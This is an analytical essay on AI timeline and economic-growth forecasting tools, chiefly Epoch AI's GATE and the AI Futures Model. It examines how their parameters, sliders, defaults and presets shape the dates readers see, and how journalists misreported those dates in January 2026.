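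The third switch prevents people from changing tasks. By default, a worker whose task AI takes over moves to another one without delay or cost. With the switch on, that worker's labor adds nothing to the tasks AI can't do. In the table above, the gain from automating half of all tasks then falls from 3.1 times to 2.0 times. That is a big difference in the level of output, but it matters less when spread over several years of very fast growth, and *GATE* describes the usual effect on the growth path as modest.

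Potlogea and Ho turned on all three together, with a research factor of 10 and investors who gave even odds to full automation and to a ceiling of 30%. Growth was then 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. Growth still became explosive around full automation. The research switch alone barely changed initial investment, perhaps because it affects only research and not the returns to buying chips. With investor uncertainty added, initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

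### Correction or tuning

Adding mechanisms because the output looks wrong is risky. Potlogea and Ho write that the more bottlenecks they add to moderate the model's output, the more they have to ask whether they are forcing it to produce the outcome they want. The switches are off by default for this reason.

The switches can reasonably be called a correction. An absurd result is evidence that something is missing from a model, and all three mechanisms have support from outside GATE. Economists have studied research spillovers and the difficulty of changing jobs for decades, and no investor has perfect foresight. The designers also stopped long before the output looked normal, which they would not have done if they were tuning the model to match reality. Even with the research and uncertainty switches on, planned investment is about 75 times the actual level, which was around 0.2% of world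 output when GATE came out.

But the search for missing mechanisms was limited to those that would lower growth. The designers left out productivity growth outside AI, which would raise growth, because it often makes growth too fast for their method to handle. The research switch can only reduce investment, although Golub doubted that companies do too little AI research, since they don't pay for the harm it may cause and may overinvest in a race for a monopoly. The paper doesn't cite a study for the switch's default value of 8. A reader can set the strength of the switch almost anywhere, and it is tempting to stop when the growth rate looks believable.

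One way to tell correction from tuning is to adjust the model to one set of facts and check whether it fits another. Current AI investment would be a suitable test because companies report what they spend, but GATE doesn't match it with or without the switches. Potlogea and Ho treat this failure partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they acknowledge that investors may know something important that the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it, because a model that can't account for this year's spending is weak evidence about what spending ought to be.

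The switches are more useful for comparing runs than for correcting the model. A reader who thinks workers will struggle to change jobs can turn on the third switch and see that this alone doesn't stop the boom. The comparison is useful even if neither run is realistic, as long as the solver has found the optimal plan in both.

### Too fast for economists, too slow for Greenblatt

Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* is a review by Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the paper and the website. Runs were slow, and the page gave so little sign of working that Greenblatt at first thought it was broken. The simulation never finished on one combination of settings. The calculator app shows results instantly, so a reader can try dozens of values and get a feel for each. Slow runs discourage that kind of exploration and the repeated small changes that Epoch AI recommends for catching errors.

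GATE has presets for the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of its parameter estimates. Even the 95th-percentile preset gave a much less aggressive takeoff than Greenblatt's own median expectation. Greenblatt asked for presets closer to such views, "to the extent this is possible in the model", but suspected that it wasn't possible, though problems with the site made this hard to establish. In the equations, more computation means more digital workers or a wider range of tasks, but never workers who think faster or better than people. Greenblatt considered this omission fatal. Potlogea and Ho confirm part of this criticism. In GATE, AI can't rapidly improve itself through software alone unless the whole economy grows by something like 1,000% a year.

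Most of the economists' objections point toward slower growth. Benzell asked how anyone could estimate the elasticity of substitution between trimming a hedge and driving a bus, when GATE needs a single number to cover every pair of tasks. Benzell advised choosing a strongly negative ρ, because the few tasks that everything else depends on will hold the economy back even if most tasks are easy to replace. Golub, who otherwise praised the model and expected it to become a benchmark, considered the fixed ρ a significant limitation. AI that helps experienced workers today may replace them later, so the true value probably changes during the period the model covers. Both economists on the podcast also pointed out that automating physical work requires building robots first, which GATE leaves out.

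Benzell also made a suggestion that would have simplified the playground. The page could ask for the saving rate instead of the planner's preferences, β and η, since their main practical effect is to determine how much the world saves. This would bring back the kind of assumption that Davidson entered by hand. But very few people have an opinion about η, while most can form one about whether the world will save 25% or 40% of its income.

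Neither Benzell nor Fradkin thought GATE was good at prediction. Fradkin valued it for connecting two fields, since technologists and economists can now point to the particular equation or number they disagree about. Both reviews and the podcast support his view, because most of the objections in them are to specific parts of the model, even though Greenblatt and the economists disagree with it in nearly opposite ways.

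### Rebuilding the playground with AI

In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI tested whether an AI agent could rebuild the GATE playground. The researcher gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the paper, the original web page, descriptions of the graphs and the range of every parameter. The original code was private, so the agent probably hadn't seen it in training. It soon produced a working website that looked convincing, but many of the forecasts were very different from GATE's, and the mode for comparing two scenarios was missing. The researcher judged the replica unusable and gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026, rising to 50% by late 2027. Coding agents have improved a great deal since February, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

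The researcher thought the numerical solver was the hardest part because getting it right would probably mean checking many graphs and trying again. Inconsistencies in the written description may have added to the difficulty. *GATE* gives the default ceiling on software efficiency as 1e4 in one place and 1e5 in another, and it sets φ for software at 0.32, whereas the ratio and the λ in Epoch AI's documentation imply 0.11. Anyone rebuilding or checking the model would have to guess which values the real page uses.

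In the replica, growth started at 5% to 6% a year, fell to 3% as automation increased, and returned to 5% to 6% around full automation. A careful reader might have noticed that a drop in growth during an AI boom is odd. But the researcher said most economists would probably find these numbers more plausible than GATE's own.

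## Which inputs get a slider: the AI Futures Model site

The AI Futures Model simulates one leading AI company, which divides its computing power in fixed percentages between training, experiments and running AI coders. Unlike GATE, it doesn't search for the best plan. Thomas Kwa asked the developers why they didn't assume the best possible division. One of them answered that the choice had seemed less important than others, and that finding the best division might make the equations harder to solve. The site can recalculate a forecast in about a second, partly because the model skips that search. The model has 33 parameters, so the designers had to decide which ones readers would see first.

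### How a setting becomes a date

The model has three stages, which all use the same equations. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI takes over "research taste", the AI Futures Project's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

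The first stage produces the date that most readers look for. In the December 2025 version it started from METR's measurements of the time horizon of AI systems, and went through four steps:

1. Convert the trend from dates to effective compute, by calculating how fast the company's effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone.
2. Extend the trend until the time horizon reaches the length that the reader thinks AC requires. The effective compute at that point is the requirement for AC.
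3. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do. The curve has to match today's estimated coding uplift and reach 100% at the requirement.
4. Simulate the company's research until its effective compute meets the requirement. That is the date of AC.

The model includes the first step because time alone doesn't improve AI. If companies buy chips more slowly after 2030, the time horizon should also grow more slowly, and a trend line based only on dates wouldn't reflect that slowdown.

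The simulation in the fourth step works roughly as follows:

R = T × X

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

X is how much experimental work the company gets done, T is its research taste, and R is the resulting research effort. S is software efficiency, and β (beta) determines how much harder it becomes to improve. Raising S increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding. That raises X, and the loop repeats.

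X depends on coding labor and on computing power for experiments. A production function like Davidson's, with ρ at −2, combines the coding labor of people and AI. Doubling this labor makes coding only about 1.4 times as fast. Computing power would limit research even with unlimited coding labor, but nobody knows by how much. The forecasters' 90% range for the speedup in research from unlimited coding labor is 2 to about 200 times.

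If a reader raises the time horizon that AC requires, AC arrives later for two reasons. The company needs more effective compute to reach AC. The automation curve also stretches, so AI does less of the coding along the way and the company progresses more slowly.

In the second stage, the main question is how quickly AI gains research taste. The model gives the median researcher at the company a taste of 1 and the best a taste of 3.7 (on Eli Lifland's original estimate). AI replaces each researcher it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average after those replacements. The average therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and quickly once it is better than most of the researchers.

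The third stage is explosive if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each doubling of research speed then takes less time than the last, even without more computing power or better coding. With Lifland's median values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but successive doublings got faster in 38% of Lifland's Monte Carlo runs. The stage also has milestones for abilities outside AI research, including superintelligence, but the AI Futures Project calculates these only very roughly.

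### Five sliders and an advanced section

The front page has three main graphs with five sliders beneath them. According to the AI Futures Project, the sliders control the five parameters that most influence the results. A separate page covers the sensitivity analysis, which one of the developers described as basic. The remaining parameters are in an advanced section, along with checkboxes that switch off parts of the model to simplify it. A clickable diagram leads to a full explanation of the equations.

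This layout suits readers who want to try out the main disagreements in a few minutes better than those who want to check the model. Kwa found the number of parameters overwhelming and felt forced to trust whoever had estimated them. The equations were hidden in expandable sections, with no single list of equations or symbols. Kwa asked Claude to compile one, but some terms remained undefined, probably because Claude couldn't read the whole page. He understood the model only after talking with two of its developers for about an hour, which most readers can't do.

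Each time a reader moves a slider, the page sends the settings to a server, which solves the equations and returns new graphs. Kwa wanted a delay closer to a tenth of a second. The developers had already tried hard to speed up the page and thought an instant response might take a lot more engineering. At one second per update, a reader can easily try several values of one parameter, but trying every combination of ten values for each of the five main parameters would take more than a day.

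### When each doubling gets easier

The slider labeled "How much easier/harder each coding time horizon doubling gets" sets a value, g. Each doubling of the time horizon requires g times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the previous doubling. When effective compute grows exponentially, the time horizon also grows exponentially if g is 1, faster than exponentially if g is below 1, and slower if g is above 1, which the page also allows.

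If the first doubling takes one unit of effort, then n doublings take

1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1) = (1 − g^n) / (1 − g)

When g is below 1, g^n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds 1/(1 − g). At g = 0.9 this limit is ten units, which is enough for infinitely many doublings. At g = 1, ten units are enough for only ten doublings.

The forecasters chose an infinite time horizon deliberately. They expect that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. If so, the time horizon has to become infinite at some point, which an exponential trend never does. A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog objected that any finite system has a finite time horizon. Chess programs, for example, are far better than people but don't solve infinitely long puzzles. The physicist also thought that an AI wouldn't need an infinite time horizon to replace programmers,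 and that reliably completing one-month tasks might be enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an exponential trend with a lower threshold for AC was a reasonable view, and that the site could represent it. But this takes two changes, one to g and one to the threshold. The table shows what happens when a reader makes only one of them. It is a simplified calculation, in which the time horizon starts at half an hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months and effective compute keeps growing at its current rate. A year of work counts as 2,000 hours. The three-year threshold was Kokotajlo's in December 2025 and the 125-year threshold was Lifland's. (The site displayed Lifland's as 130 years because of rounding.)

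| g | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a three-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 32 | 42 | 48 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 55 | 68 |
| 1 | 46 | 75 | 104 |

The physicist's view is in the bottom left corner, at 46 months. A forecaster who chooses g = 0.9 and a 125-year threshold is in the top right, at 48 months. They disagree about both inputs but get almost the same date. If the second forecaster moves only the g slider to match the physicist's trend, the wait rises to 104 months, based on a combination of inputs that neither of them believes.

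The threshold's effect also depends on g. Raising the threshold from three years to 125 adds six months at g = 0.9 but 30 months at g = 1, so the designers' choice of main sliders may not suit a reader who starts from other values.

### Three dates from one setting

Three people tried g = 1 on the December 2025 version of the model and published their results. Kokotajlo's AC date moved from 2029 to 2034. A forum reader got 2042. Kwa got 2049, and reported in a METR note that changing the same slider could move AC to as early as 2028.

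Kokotajlo's date was the earliest of the three largely because a three-year threshold takes about five fewer doublings to reach than a 125-year one. Neither Kwa nor the forum reader listed their other settings, so we can't tell why their dates are seven years apart. Counting from December 2025, the table's 75 months end in early 2032 and its 104 months in mid-2034. The full model spreads the dates out more because it assumes that growth in computing power and in the human workforce will slow down, which makes late doublings take longer than early ones.

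Kokotajlo doubted that it made sense to hold the other parameters fixed. Switching to an exponential trend changes what a time horizon means. On the usual interpretation, an AI with a three-year time horizon is a better choice than a person for tasks shorter than three years and a worse one for longer tasks. On an exponential trend, AIs would always be worse than people at sufficiently long tasks. Someone who believes in an exponential trend must therefore mean something else by a time horizon, and would probably choose a different threshold.

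The present doubling time raises a similar problem. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, doubling about every four months. When Kokotajlo entered four months and kept g at 1, AC arrived in 2030 instead of 2034. But a reader could take the recent speedup as a sign that doublings are getting easier, and lower g instead. Kokotajlo leaned against that interpretation because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially, and because companies had just greatly expanded one kind of training, which they couldn't keep doing at the same pace. A reader who uses the same data to both shorten the doubling time and lower g counts the evidence twice, and can't see the mistake on the graphs.

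The g slider belongs to the first stage, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 also lengthened the time from AC to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four, which surprised Kwa. One of the developers suspected that this happened only because takeoff started later, when computing power was growing more slowly, and ran a test. Raising g to 0.99 gave AC in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Leaving g alone and raising the doubling time to 9.5 months gave nearly the same dates, December 2039 and February 2044. The developer then tried to reach the same date by changing only the threshold, but the slider's maximum wasn't high enough. This is expected when g is below 1, because the later doublings take so little effort.

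The test supports the developer's explanation, though the developer added that a higher requirement also flattens the automation curve, which may lengthen takeoff a little. It also shows that readers can get the same date from different beliefs, because all three time-horizon settings affect the rest of the model only through one number, the effective compute that AC requires. If two readers both get 2040, one may think progress is slow today and the other that it will get harder later.

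The forecasters made the same kind of changes themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, and Kokotajlo also cut the threshold from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the simplified calculation with g at 0.9, Kokotajlo's new threshold shortens the forecast by about two months and his new doubling time by about eleven. The change in doubling time also had more evidence behind it, since it was based on new METR data, while Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

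### Time horizon, uplift or revenue

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project considered the time-horizon method serviceable but very weak in two respects. Nobody knew what time horizon AC requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about g, and their different values could produce vastly different dates. Kwa had raised a more basic problem in January, that it is unclear what a three-year time horizon means. An AI with that horizon might complete a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person gets, or with less.

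The August version offers three ways to set the requirement for AC. Coding uplift is now the main one, but readers can switch to time horizon or revenue with a dropdown above the second graph. For the group's published forecasts, each forecaster weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and the program combines the results.

Three things determine the part of the model that calculates coding labor: today's uplift, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and the capability level at which AI can do them all. The time-horizon method sets that capability level by extending a separate trend. With the uplift method, the user instead enters how fast uplift is growing today. That growth rate determines how steeply the automation curve rises, and the program can then follow the curve to the point where AI meets the definition of AC.

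The user therefore no longer has to choose a threshold or a value for g. The forecasters still expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but this matters much less than it does for time horizons. In the small uplift calculator, for example, a large change in the threshold moved the date by only a few months. A 20x speedup also has a clearer meaning than a time horizon of 125 years.

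The revenue method extrapolates the relation between the leading AI company's yearly revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The method also requires a guess at how much revenue a company would have when it first achieves AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies devote to customers. The forecasters expected growth to slow for such reasons, so they entered a yearly growth factor of five to seven instead of ten.

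All three methods gave similar dates for AC. This struck Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters without working out the results, and made him slightly more confident in the forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about computing power, and the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland did look at the results of the simplified uplift model first.

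The uplift method still needs a lot of judgment. The main advantage of using time horizons instead is that they are easier to measure. The evidence on uplift consists of a few studies and surveys that disagree. In February Kwa argued that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the forecast much more than time horizons do. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters doubted this, but agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of the year.

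A reader of the August post questioned whether making programmers faster means AI can replace them. If AI makes programmers a hundred times faster but can't do anything without them, a company that fires them all gets nothing done, so no amount of uplift would be enough for AC. This is a strong objection to the three-input calculator, where AC is defined as a level of uplift. The objection applies less to the full model, where AI must be able to do every coding task to count as AC. But the full model also assumes that AI will eventually do them all, since its automation curve has a ceiling above 100%.

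The uplift method makes the height of this ceiling more important. Under the time-horizon method, the program calculated the requirement first and then made the curve reach 100% there, so the ceiling couldn't change the requirement. Under the uplift method, the program finds the requirement by following the curve to 100%. If AI can do half of all coding tasks today and the curve's current slope is held fixed, lowering the ceiling from 105% to 101% puts the 100% mark about 44% further away, measured in factors of ten of effective compute. The delay in years would be smaller because AI speeds up research along the way. But the date now depends partly on how hard the last few tasks are, and surveys of today's programmers provide little evidence about that.

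The August version also changed the equations so that better algorithms take effect only when the company trains a new model with them. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, so a reader who entered the same takeoff settings as before would get a somewhat slower takeoff.

The forecasts changed again in November, for a reason largely unrelated to the three methods. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had not expected AI to speed up research this much so soon, and all of them now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The model normally calculates this acceleration from the other settings, so METR's estimate was a check on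 many of them, including those in the advanced section.

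## Default values and why readers take them for forecasts

Visitors to a playground see the default result first, and it looks like a forecast because it is a date on a research group's site. It usually comes from a single run of the model with each parameter at its median, the value the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. The forecaster's own prediction may be years earlier or later.

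### Four numbers that look alike

In January 2026 the members of the AI Futures Project tried to clear up a confusion about their forecasts, and had to distinguish four kinds of date:

- the model's output when every parameter is at its median
- the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, by which half of the simulated futures have reached the milestone
- the single most likely year, also called the mode
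- the forecaster's all-things-considered median

Setting every parameter to its median can give a different result from the model's median forecast, though it is easy to assume the two are the same. Suppose a project has two stages, and each takes 1, 2 or 10 years with equal chance, independently of the other. The median for each stage is 2 years, so median settings give a total of 4. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, so the median total is 11. The total is 4 years or less only if neither stage takes ten years, which has a chance of 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The gap is larger with five such stages, where median settings give 10 years but the median total is 23.

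The gap can also go the other way. Davidson's best-guess inputs gave a takeoff of five years, while the Monte Carlo median was three. Because the direction varies, a reader can't correct for the gap without running the simulation.

The most likely year tends to come before the median, because a milestone can't arrive before today but may be many decades away. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The half of the probability that falls after mid-2032 is spread over so many years that none of them is very likely.

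In January 2026, Lifland's all-things-considered forecast for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and ignores possible shortages of training data. Lifland's forecast for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, both of which would speed up takeoff.

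### The January 2026 articles

When the AI Futures Model site opened in December 2025, its front page showed a run on Lifland's median settings, with a note in the top left corner identifying them as his. Several news outlets then reported that the group behind *AI 2027* had delayed its predictions, and most of them attributed the displayed dates to Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member.

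The AI Futures Project replied later that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorts the errors into three groups. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the project had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with the new model's output on median settings, and also implied that the default result was Kokotajlo's view. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with the new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on social media.

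Two of the headlines fit this account. The Guardian wrote that a "leading AI expert" had delayed the timeline, and Inc that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his mind. (In the scenario, AI wipes out humanity in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.)

The charge against the Independent is only partly fair. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely. It quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030" and separately gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence in the group's new modeling, so it didn't directly attribute 2034 to him. But it never mentioned that the 2034 date depended on one forecaster's settings, so readers couldn't tell why the project leader's estimate was four years earlier than the model's. It also reported a delay of "about three years",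 although 2034 is seven years after 2027. That figure probably came from the project's comparison of its old and new models, which was about automated coding rather than superintelligence.

Trade publications spread the simpler version. TechCentral.ie reported that "Kokotajlo and his colleagues" had moved their prediction for superintelligence to 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) ran under a line saying that a leading "AI doomsayer" was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end.

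2034 wasn't Lifland's forecast either. Lifland's all-things-considered median for AGI was January 2035, and superintelligence is by definition a higher bar. If that median was a year and a half earlier than the model's, the model's median for AGI was about mid-2036, and the run on median settings reached superintelligence at least a year and a half before then, much as in the two-stage example. The table compares the change that the Independent reported with the forecasters' own changes of mind.

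| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Dates in the Independent | 2027 (most likely year) | 2034 (superintelligence, Lifland's median settings) |

If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the project assumes, Kokotajlo's forecast moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. Subtracting 2027 from 2034 gives seven years, at least twice either change.

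Readers of the AI Futures Project's own blog made a similar mistake. In comments on the December announcement, one reader called the shift from 2027 to 2031 the headline and found it so drastic that they trusted the group less. Another praised the same shift as intellectually honest. Kokotajlo replied to the second reader that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029, since he and Lifland preferred different settings. Both readers could read the full announcement, which had a separate section for each forecaster, so haste or unfamiliarity with the subject can't fully explain the mistake.

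The group accepted some of the blame, acknowledging that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, which made a correct comparison hard. It also changed the default from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that the site had opened on his values because he was the model's first author, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo even though Lifland's name was right next to the graphs. Since Kokotajlo was more prominent, showing his values would avoid the confusion.

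This was a practical fix because journalists were going to make the attribution anyway, and now it was correct. The displayed date is still the output of a single run, but in December this mattered less for Kokotajlo than for Lifland, because Kokotajlo had kept the model's median for his all-things-considered forecast and only widened the range around it.

The scenario's title had caused the same problem before the playground existed. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started writing and 2028 by the time it published. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the group made few changes to the dates. Lifland thinks the name *AI 2027* contributed to people focusing on that year, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. Changing a default date on a website takes much less work than changing the plot of a scenario,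 but somebody still has to do it, as the old defaults on takeoffspeeds.com show.

### GATE's median run in lists of forecasts

Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying broad patterns rather than for its numbers, but the numbers are the easiest part to quote. In a short history of AI forecasting, the AI Futures Project noted that GATE "predicts AGI in 2034" with its median parameters. The surrounding paragraphs give the dates that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg personally predicted, so a reader who is skimming will take 2034 for Epoch AI's prediction.

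A table removes even more context. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates from many authors in a table, with a column for how much AI adds to yearly growth. It lists 1.5% for a 2023 Goldman Sachs report and 2.8% for a paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek from the same year. The column makes predictions easy to compare, but a conditional forecast doesn't fit in it, because the conditions would take up more room than the number. GATE's default growth for 2027 would look like a very bold prediction there, even though two of the model's developers consider it extremely unlikely.

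The default graph shows a single curve shooting upward, which makes those developers look more certain than they are. Potlogea and Ho are only moderately confident in their argument for optimism about AI and growth, and they reject the view that explosive growth is essentially certain.

### Research on defaults and anchoring

Psychologists have mostly studied defaults in practical choices. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined living in a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42% chose to donate. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% chose to donate.

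*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults. On average, the default moved people's choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but this varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation from whoever had set it.

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic experiment, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

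These effect sizes don't carry over directly to sliders. The number on the rigged wheel had nothing to do with Africa, so anyone it influenced was making a mistake. A slider's default was chosen by someone who may have spent months on the question, so a reader who stays close to it may be reasoning well. The donation studies also measured what people wanted, whereas a slider records what they believe.

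The finding about recommendations is more relevant because a number already filled in on an expert's website looks like advice, despite any warning in the documentation. The advice also looks equally good for every parameter, although the AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Readers probably defer most on parameters they have never thought about, such as how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and experts may be guessing there too.

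Even AI researchers' beliefs about the future are unstable enough to depend on how a question is presented. In a 2023 survey, their answers changed a great deal depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two milestones sound similar.

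An experiment on a playground could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning visitors different starting values and recording where they leave the sliders. This might not take much extra work, since the AI Futures Model site already sends each new setting to a server. The experiment wouldn't explain the January articles, though, because the journalists' errors suggest that they misunderstood whose number they were reading, which has little to do with where a slider starts.

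### What presets and ranges suggest

A preset can keep readers from choosing combinations of values that nobody believes. On takeoffspeeds.com, for example, a preset can lower the training requirement and narrow the gap at the same time.

A preset's name can be misleading. The 95th-percentile preset for GATE's parameters represents a much more extreme combination than its name suggests, which is a future with a one-in-twenty chance of being exceeded. If two parameters are independent, the chance that both are at or beyond their 95th percentiles is one in 400, and GATE has dozens of parameters. Greenblatt still found the preset's takeoff too slow and asked for faster presets.

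Presets named after people or groups avoid this problem. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute collected values for another Epoch AI model, the Direct Approach, from a forecasting tournament. The participants included superforecasters, who have unusually good records on past questions, and domain experts.

| Input | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
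| Progress in algorithms (factors of ten per year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Current spending | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |

The superforecasters' ranges for both growth rates lie entirely below Epoch AI's, even though the superforecasters gave 90% intervals and Epoch AI gave 80% intervals. Over ten years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by almost 3, and growth of 34% by almost 19. Someone who saw only the default would not know that respected forecasters disagreed this much. The comparison doesn't show who was right, but spending on AI has grown far faster than the superforecasters expected.

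The ends of a slider also suggest which values are reasonable, and the middle looks like a safe compromise. GATE accepts values of ρ from −5 to −0.2, but the published estimates behind the default correspond to about −1.2 to −0.15. On an evenly spaced slider, nearly four fifths of the length is therefore below all of those estimates. A cautious reader who chooses the middle gets −2.6, and automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by 1.9 instead of 3.1.

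If the slider showed the elasticity of substitution instead, with the same model and permitted values, it would run from 0.17 to 0.83. The midpoint would be 0.5, which is a ρ of −1 and well within the published range, and at that setting output would rise 2.5 times.

The builder also chooses which outcomes the page covers. One dashboard, created to counter pessimistic stories like *AI 2027*, starts with four possible futures, including an open frontier and a state-run system. Readers then adjust sliders to match how fast they expect technology to advance. According to the introduction, this will help them picture enormous economic growth and benefits to humanity. The AI Futures Model site instead tracks milestones on the way to superintelligence. Readers can't compare the two views by moving the sliders on both sites, because the sites measure different things.

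### Better first screens

Naming the forecaster is the simplest remedy, but the January articles show that a note beside the graph isn't enough. Showing Kokotajlo's and Lifland's curves on the same graph when the page opens, each labeled with his name, would probably work better. A journalist would then have to choose between two dates, and would almost certainly notice that they come from different people. But readers tend to defer to famous names, so some may pick a person to trust and never look at the parameters.

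Removing the default would force readers to think before they see an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for economic forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes with a tool in which readers submit their own predictions and get an image comparing them with economists' predictions. (Readers who arrive from the article have already seen the main results, such as the 14% chance that economists give to exceptionally rapid AI progress, so some anchoring remains.)

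Leaving inputs blank works for a few questions about familiar quantities. In the organ donation experiment, people who had to choose without a default did so without trouble, but they were answering one question about their own wishes. Readers are unlikely to fill in 33 empty boxes, and most would have to guess at nearly all of them. A playground could instead leave only its main sliders blank, or ask for the reader's expected date before showing the model's.

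Showing a probability distribution first prevents more of the confusion. The AI Futures Project's home page now shows team members' distributions for when AI will fully automate software engineering, and links to the playground separately. A journalist may still report only the median, but that would be a much smaller error than the ones in January, because the median would come from a person's actual forecast.

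A playground can't easily produce a distribution for settings that the reader has just entered. At one second per run, 1,000 draws would take about 17 minutes on a single processor, and GATE is slower still. But forecasters can prepare their own distributions in advance, so the page could open with those and introduce the sliders afterwards to show what would change the forecast.

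## Tuning inputs toward an answer already held

A reader who changes a playground's defaults is most tempted to stop when the forecast date looks right. This can happen without any dishonesty, because several values usually seem reasonable for each input, and someone who already expects AGI in 2040 will find the ones that produce that date more reasonable.

### Many settings, one date

Tuning is easy because many inputs feed into one date. In the coding-uplift calculator, a reader can choose any two inputs and solve for the third. In the AI Futures Model, a reader could in principle set 32 of the 33 parameters freely and adjust the last one to get the date they want, provided that parameter affects the date enough.

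Solving the calculator's formula for the doubling time gives

D = M / log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where M is the number of months until the Automated Coder (AC) arrives. On Daniel Kokotajlo's values, an uplift of 2 today and 20 at AC, the logarithm is about 4.25. AC in 12 months then needs a doubling time of 2.8 months, and AC in ten years needs 28. The table gives the doubling time, in months, that each date needs if the other inputs change too.

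| Uplift today | Uplift at AC | AC in 12 months | AC in May 2028 | AC in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 20 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.8 | 5 | 28 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.5 | 8 | 45 |
| 2 | 32 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 24 |

Every row can produce every date, so two readers who both expect AC in May 2028 may disagree by a factor of more than three about how much AI helps engineers today, and by a factor of 2.5 about the doubling time.

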